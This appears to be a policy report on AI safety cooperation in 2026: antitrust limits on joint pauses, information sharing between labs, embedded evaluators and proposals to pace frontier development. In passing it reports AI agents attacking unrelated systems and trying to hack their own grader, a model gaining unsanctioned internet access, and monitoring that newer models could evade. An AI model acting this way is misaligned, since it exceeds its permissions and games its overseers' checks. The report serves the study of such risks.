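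President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a promise about conduct and transfers no technical knowledge. It is also vague, since an officer who spent five seconds approving a list of targets drawn up by AI would arguably satisfy it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

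The competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. He had named testing and human control as topics for the dialogue, but not verification tools, which the two countries would need before either could rely on the other to keep to a limit on the pace of AI.

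## Sharing safety work between competing companies

Companies in the same country can share safety work without a treaty, and American developers already share some of it. But antitrust law limits agreements between rival companies, though not between governments, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly is close to the kind of deal the law is meant to prevent.

### What the companies exchange

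Publishing safety work reaches more developers than any other way of sharing it. When Anthropic released the software that runs its alignment agents, every rival could use it immediately without signing an agreement. A publisher can hold back some material, as developers of closed models do with the weights and usually the training data, but it can't choose who reads the rest. If Anthropic would trust OpenAI but not a careless developer with a finding, it needs a more restricted way to share it.

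The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit launched in 2023, provides one. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named its six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

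- Vulnerabilities are flaws in models or their safeguards, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt training data.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attack and how it works.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

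For example, if Google finds a prompt that gets weapons advice out of its model, it can warn the other five companies without explaining how it trained the model, and each can check whether the prompt works on its own models. A warning about a capability of concern reveals more, because it also shows how far the company's models have advanced.

Sharing is voluntary, and the companies' lawyers helped define its scope, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Methods for training a model to be honest do not fit any of these three categories. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the Forum has published very few details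 of how the arrangement works, so outsiders cannot judge how much the members share or how quickly.

For biological risks, the Frontier Model Forum has proposed something close to Karnofsky's selective sharing. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the proposal would divide information from safety tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what a company should keep to itself.

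OpenAI and Anthropic went further in 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models to find problems the developer might have missed, and shared the results. They tested only models that were already public, so customers were already exposed to any flaws the tests found. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have left out unreleased models for fear of regulators. They may also not have wanted a competitor to see what they were about to launch.

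The newest channel is the one we know least about. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). In his reported remarks, Lehane gave the purpose of the talks but not their content. The companies might be exchanging safety methods, test results or plans for future models, and the law treats these very differently.

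### The two tests in antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. But agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means that once a court finds that competitors made one, it does not consider their reasons or whether anyone was worse off.

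Suppose three bakeries jointly pay an engineer to find out why their ovens catch fire. A court would apply the rule of reason and probably approve, since the bakeries still compete for customers. If the three instead agree to bake fewer loaves, the agreement is probably illegal per se, even if they sincerely believe that it would prevent fires by keeping bakers from getting tired.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but states and private parties can sue too, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If a court decided that an agreement had cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the companies would owe $720 million, three times the subscribers' total loss of $240 million. A federal promise not to prosecute would not stop states or private parties from suing.

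### Sharing a method

A company that gives a rival a technique for reducing deception helps the rival make a better product, and both remain free to compete. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good defence. A 1984 law, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures that qualify and can limit damages to actual losses, which would be $240 million in the example above.

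The companies would still have to avoid discussing prices and launch dates. The antitrust risk also grows if they agree not to release any model without the new technique, because that agreement limits what each company can sell, even though it might make everyone safer.

### Testing a rival's unreleased model

Testing an unreleased model does not restrict output either, so the rule of reason would probably apply too. But the tester learns how capable its rival's next model is and can guess when it will appear. If OpenAI found Anthropic's next model disappointing, it could postpone its own launch or keep its prices up. Felstead expects more legal uncertainty here than for tests of public models.

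The same information could also be dangerous because, in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two developers who learn that they are almost level may both cut corners. A company could reduce both problems by letting only a few testers see the rival's AI system and keeping them out of decisions about its own products. Alternatively, it could give the system to an outside evaluator.

### Agreeing to pause

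A joint pause is the hardest case, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on what holds the scheme together:

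| What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | The others may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate | One company's failed test still stops another's work, which looks like coordination |
| They sign an agreement with one another | High, and possibly illegal per se | The more binding the agreement, the clearer the evidence against them |
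| A law orders them to stop at a set level of danger | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Game theorists would advise the companies to make firm commitments, check on one another and punish cheating. But each step would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company's lawyers might therefore prefer the weakest version of the agreement, even though it is the least likely to work.

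Felstead notes that courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule when an arrangement is unfamiliar, or when an industry could not exist without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI companies can sell models without agreeing on anything, so they would have to argue that a safety pause is unfamiliar.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In the 1970s an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act, because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public. An AI company could answer that a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought its product, and would be far worse than the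 collapse of a badly built bridge. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause for these reasons, but doubts that a company would risk years of litigation.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily a safety commitment could create a legal problem. The company promises that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to assist it, and a court might treat the resulting deal as an agreement to restrict output. The promise is too vague to test today because the charter does not define a careful rival or say who would judge how close it was.

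### Do the companies need a waiver?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. He asked the government to mediate their discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Lehane also saw no need for one and pointed to airlines, which share safety information even though they compete.

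*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some experts agree with OpenAI. They think the Obama administration's guidance, which told companies they could exchange information to defend against cyberattacks, also covers AI safety. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) favours a new law, so that companies are not deterred from legitimate work on security risks. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has also called for clearer protections.

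Whether companies can legally cooperate depends on what they want to do. OpenAI is probably right about a warning that a jailbreak works on several models, since such a warning doesn't limit anyone's output. The airline comparison doesn't extend to a slowdown, because airlines share accident data without agreeing to fly fewer planes. A company may not share even ordinary safety work if its lawyers are unsure whether it's legal, so a rule confirming what is already legal could increase sharing.

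The government could provide some certainty without a waiver. From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on how competitors could work together, including "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to cause harm. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors in 2026. New guidelines could explain how the agencies would judge joint safety work. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan before they begin. Neither the guidelines nor the department's view would bind states or private plaintiffs, but both would help reassure a company's lawyers.

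### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide and ask for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

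*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that the companies should pace development and committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, and Hassabis also supported the essay. The plaintiffs even cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

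The plaintiffs object to competitors making the decision privately, not to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

To win, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies did more than share an opinion. An executive who writes "I agree" may be endorsing an argument without promising to do anything, and a company may slow down because it independently decided to. Altman's commitment is stronger evidence than Musk's three words, but the private talks could matter more than either. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the complaint alleges that company representatives had met regularly since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a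 statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs also need to show what the agreement cost them. They argue that a subscription includes ongoing improvements, so a customer who pays the same price for slower improvement is overcharged. They concede in their complaint that the effect on products had not yet appeared when they sued. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released better models. Those models might have improved even faster without an agreement, so the releases don't disprove the claim, but they make any loss hard to measure.

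By 3 October none of the companies had answered the complaint, and no court had allowed the four plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The first case conference is scheduled for 23 December 2026.

### The Banks–Schiff proposal

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data from American models. The bill overlaps with what the Frontier Model Forum's members already share, but explicitly adds loss of control and extraction by Chinese companies. As reported, the exemption covers sharing information but not agreements to slow down, so it would do little for the defendants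 in the lawsuit.

Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that supporters of the proposal had tried to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said the proposal was already in the bill, but the publication judged that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of 2026.

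The proposal resembles the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyberattacks. That law shows that Congress will sometimes make such an exception, but the exception can lapse. Its protections depend on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December 2026, and banks and utilities have asked Congress to extend them to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

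Felstead has proposed a separate exception for pauses. The law on joint research does not protect agreements to restrict output, but Congress could amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The restriction would have a time limit, and the process would be public and open to review.

### Is safety cooperation a cover for a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". He accused the dominant companies of using fear to write the rules for everyone else. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was also "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because regulation can keep out new competitors while the exemption lets the existing ones cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the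 companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The waiver in Amodei's essay is much narrower.

Gomez competes with these companies, but the worry applies whatever his motives or theirs. Suppose three companies each spend $10 billion a year developing new models. If they agree to halve that, each saves $5 billion, and customers keep paying the same price because no rival offers anything better. Each company would make this extra profit whether its executives sincerely feared a catastrophe or had invented the danger.

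Supporters of cooperation reply that other industries have shared safety information for years without becoming cartels. Exchanging jailbreaks does not raise prices or reduce output. This defends sharing but not a slowdown, which does reduce output. Competition makes companies improve their products faster, which is partly why it is dangerous in the race models and partly why antitrust law protects it. Even a slowdown meant only to improve safety would therefore delay better products for customers.

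The terms of an agreement can make abuse harder, even though nobody can settle the dispute by examining the executives' motives. A slowdown is easier to defend if a government approves it, outside experts decide when the danger justifies it, and it expires unless those experts renew it. Ferguson's suspicion would be justified if the members alone decided how long the agreement lasted. Small companies should also be able to meet the safety rules without paying for a large legal department.

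### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can share safety information through embedded evaluators instead of giving it directly to a rival. The evaluators can examine unreleased models and internal records, then publish their conclusions about the risks, while the company keeps its weights, code and training methods private.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

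OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's arrangement appears to give one evaluator a wider view, while OpenAI's involves more organisations, which may notice different problems. An agreed scope keeps an evaluator focused, but it could also exclude the project that matters most. The redaction terms are hard for outsiders to compare. Almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so OpenAI's right to redact could cover a lot if used fully. How much Anthropic can remove depends on how it interprets "narrow".

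Delays in reporting matter most if companies agree on a pace of development, because a company that cheats can extend its lead until its rivals find out. Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that a three-month delay could change which of them is ahead. OpenAI can only request a delay, and an evaluator that could refuse would be a better safeguard. Anthropic's promise not to veto reports does not by itself rule out delaying them.

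METR's work with both companies could be especially useful if METR found that both were relying on a monitoring method their newest models could evade. It could then warn the public without telling either company about the other's models. Each company has its own arrangement with METR, as in the auditor version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but neither has to pause because of what METR finds. This makes the arrangement much easier to defend under antitrust law, though it also means a bad report may affect only public opinion.

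Evaluators do not replace the other channels. An evaluator can report that one company's model deceives its users less than another's. That helps customers and governments, but the company with the more deceptive model still needs its rival's method to fix the problem, and the rival may have redacted it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are looking at and point out what they have missed. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can do this. On 9 October 2026, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

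OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

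Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have permission to work with an evaluator and still send it information the company's rules protect. A company may also enforce a real rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot tell which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were.

OpenAI announced its agreement with METR about five weeks later, so the dispute did not lead it to shut the evaluator out. But access to documents is less useful if employees are afraid to say which ones matter. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help, as would a way for the evaluator to hear concerns without the employee's manager knowing. OpenAI could still punish someone who leaked model weights or trade secrets, but employees would know in advance that they were allowed to answer METR's questions.

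## Plans to slow the frontier and what they cost in lead time

An embedded evaluator can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the company must first decide how much of its lead it is willing to give up. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls slowing down for safety "capability restraint". One developer can do it alone, companies or allied countries can do it together, or nearly the whole world can agree to it.

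### One developer spends its own lead

A developer that is ahead can slow down, use the time for safety work, and speed up again before its rivals overtake it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". The developer needs nobody's permission, and the plan gives no government new powers. But the developer must actually be ahead and know roughly by how much, and the safety work must fit into the time available. Getting a longer lead means racing first, and if every company races to get a lead it can burn, they might all end up without much of a lead.

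A developer can also drop out of the race by slowing down even though it will fall behind. It could still publish safety research, and would have more staff and computing power for it. The companies still racing would be as dangerous as before unless they used that research.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer (2025) considers when a responsible developer should slow down, using an imagined company called Magma, like the one in Karnofsky's nearcast. Magma is within a few months of the frontier and expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years. Clymer advises it to give up no more than about 5% of its pace for safety until AI makes software research on AI about three times as fast as it was with 2024 models. Before that point, he argues, models are not dangerous enough to justify losing position, and rivals would probably not slow down in response. Meanwhile, Magma's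 safety staff prepare by warning the public, learning how to get reliable safety research out of AI systems, and working on security that could keep out a determined state.

The main reason to wait is that a month of lead will be worth more once AI can speed up safety research. If AI help makes that research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma gets 80 months' worth of research. This assumes that Magma can tell good AI research from bad. Clymer thinks much of the help would be wasted if it arrived suddenly, because so few people have worked out how to evaluate it.

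Once AI has sped up research this much, Clymer would choose a long coordinated pause whenever one seems plausible. If a pause doesn't seem plausible and Magma is still among the leaders, Magma should aim to hand its research over to AI agents that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff. If Magma is about to fall far behind, it should "self-destruct", which means putting far more of its resources into safety and advocacy, and perhaps halting its capability research. A company six months behind might have only a few months before the leaders stop listening to it. Clymer holds these last two recommendations only weakly.

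Anthropic may already have reached the point where the plan stops recommending full speed. Clymer guessed that a threefold speedup in software research would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The two measures differ, but they are close enough to make the later part of Clymer's plan the relevant one.

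### Companies or allied countries slow down together

If all the leading American companies slow down equally, the time they gain is limited by their joint lead over everyone outside the agreement. For this to work, every company near the front must take part and be able to see that the others are complying, and outsiders must be far enough behind.

Carlsmith puts more hope in regulation than in private agreements between developers, which antitrust law makes risky. Under the arrangement he describes, a developer that wants to take a potentially dangerous step gives a government agency a safety case, a detailed argument, with evidence, that the step is safe. The agency can read the developer's secrets because it doesn't build AI and has rules against leaking them. The developers keep competing and share nothing with one another, much as aircraft makers do while a regulator certifies their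 planes. Allied countries could adopt the same rules.

That joint lead over the best open-weight models is about six months, and Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Safety researchers would therefore need projects they can finish in months, such as securing model weights, improving monitoring and having AI agents work on known kinds of misbehaviour. The kind of slow theoretical work Soares describes would take too long.

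### Nearly everyone slows down

If China takes part, the time available no longer depends on the American lead over China. Both governments would have to take the danger seriously, be able to check on each other, and keep other countries from racing ahead. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could do this for at least a few years by controlling computing power. Only a few companies, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and large data centres are hard to hide.

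Better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader pauses and a secret project has a fraction f of its computing power, the project catches up after:

8 × log₂(1 / f) months

With 10% of the leader's computing power, this takes about 27 months, and with 1% it takes about 53. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would be working on them, or faster if AI systems did the work. Either way, the limit on computing power would have to fall over time, and a pause of several decades would be much harder to maintain than one of a few years.

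A long delay also does harm even if everyone complies, because people remain exposed to dangers that safe and very capable AI might remove. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1% a year. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much one cares about future generations. He expects the first few years of extra alignment research to pass this test easily. He reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, would accept a delay of a few years at most.

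With several years, researchers could test alignment methods thoroughly on one generation of models before anyone built the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use the time to make people more intelligent, so that those people could solve alignment themselves. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. He would rather have AI systems do alignment research, so the agreement would have to leave them enough computing power.

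### From June to September 2026

On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, warning that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. This condition protects Anthropic's position, but if every company sets it, none can pause until there is a way to verify that the others have paused too.

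In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the option to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

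Then, on 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent accidents.

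Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down when he published his first essay on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them. The incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

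His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

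Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay but left open who would slow down first and by how much. OpenAI soon had to stop again, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The pause gave OpenAI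 time to fix a particular weakness, but rivals could not know in advance when OpenAI would pause or for how long.

On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Because the accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development, the companies give up little of their lead, though the auditors could be useful if the companies later agree to a limit.

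### The waiting period and the delayed training run

Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. The most specific proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable, and a government agency could make the wait much longer.

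Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the choice of 14 days rather than 60 to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

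The promise covers only capability research, so Anthropic can use its newest model for alignment research immediately. For two weeks, alignment researchers have a better assistant than capability researchers do. But someone has to decide which projects count as alignment research. A training method that makes a model more honest and better at reasoning could count as either, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to call it alignment.

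Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Meanwhile, it moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The Straits Times adds that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Extra people can finish this kind of work in weeks. It makes the model's weights harder to steal, but it helps much less in finding out whether a model is hiding its aims.

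Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that a company can announce a short delay without investors punishing it.

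### What the waits could cost

Consider an invented company that is six months, or 182 days, ahead of its closest rival. It trains three models a year that advance the frontier and waits after each one, while its rival never waits. The most that the waits can cost it in a year is the number of models multiplied by the length of the wait:

| Wait after each model | Most it could cost in a year | Share of the six-month lead | Cost if each new model makes research 25% faster | Cost if each new model doubles the speed of research |
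|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 42 days | 23% | 8 days | 21 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 99% | 36 days | 90 days |
| 90 days | 270 days | 148% | 54 days | 135 days |

The second column is an upper bound because it treats every day of waiting as a day without progress. In reality, the company's researchers carry on with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. For a wait of W days, the loss is:

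W × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait sets the company back 14 × (1 − 1 / 1.25) = 2.8 days, and three such waits set it back about 8 days. The loss is smaller if the company would have spent part of the wait testing the model anyway. If a law makes the rival wait too, the company may lose none of its lead.

The table also shows that how much lead a developer loses by waiting depends on how much new models speed up research. Even a 90-day wait loses little if they barely speed it up, but the same wait uses up most of the lead within a year if each new model doubles the speed. A developer that waits alone therefore loses the most when recursive self-improvement is strongest, which is also when Amodei thinks waiting is most needed. This makes it hard for one company to keep waiting voluntarily, and is an argument for requiring the wait by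 law.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect. A 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement in a model, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges.

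In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining would set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing, and expected it to make up some of the delay but far from all of it. Both could be right, because the next model might come out several weeks late but include improvements that researchers found in the meantime. A company only about a month ahead would fall behind if it lost six full weeks, but not if it lost three days.

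### Are the steps too small?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic builds six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would then give humanity 84 extra days of life. Like the upper bound in the table, this figure assumes that nothing advances during the waits, so the real gain would be smaller.

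Häggström also objects to making the longer wait depend on what competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay this. He wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that AI could bring great benefits, that careful developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states might build it first if others stopped. People who are less optimistic can also oppose stopping alone. Clymer, who calls the situation "frankly horrifying", still advises a company in the leading group to stay there if a joint pause is unlikely, since it can use its position for safety research and stop later. In Gan's model, one developer slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a shared rule would.

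A company that stopped would also show that it was concerned enough about the risk to make a sacrifice, which might persuade a government to act. One reader of Clymer's plan guessed that there was perhaps a 15% chance that the other major developers would listen if the leader shut down and explained why, but expected them to ignore a company that was not in the lead. If that is right, the companies most likely to influence others by stopping also have the most to lose from it.

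Lifland shares much of Häggström's worry but views the wait more favourably, calling it "non-negligible" and useful practice. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time alignment needs. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, while Amodei wrote in his first essay of an extra year or two. By either estimate, 14 days is far too short to solve the problem. The wait is easier to defend as a trial of a rule that could later bind everyone, but that defence will look weak if no such rule follows.

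*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions the strategy behind the voluntary steps. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which good safety practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals then copy both the safety practices and the rush to superintelligence, and that the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best practices are inadequate.

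### Losing ground to China

A law that slows every American company leaves their order unchanged but uses up their shared lead over China. If that lead is six months, a 60-day wait could use up nearly all of it in a year, at the upper bound in the table. If new models speed up research by only 25%, the lead would last about five years.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei's second essay also backs three bills, including one on chip security. Tighter chip controls might lengthen the US lead but could also make China more reluctant to accept inspectors.

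Carlsmith thinks that advocates of slowing down have been too quick to dismiss this objection. A dictatorship that used AI to gain permanent control would also be a catastrophe, and some forms of restraint could make one more likely. But he also thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country that rushes to build superintelligence has a 50% chance of causing human extinction. If its less careful rival gets there first, the chance is 60%, and if neither rushes, it is 10%. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is certain to rush, but raises it by 40 if the rival would hold back. A government that rushes because it assumes its rival will cheat may start a race that could have been avoided.

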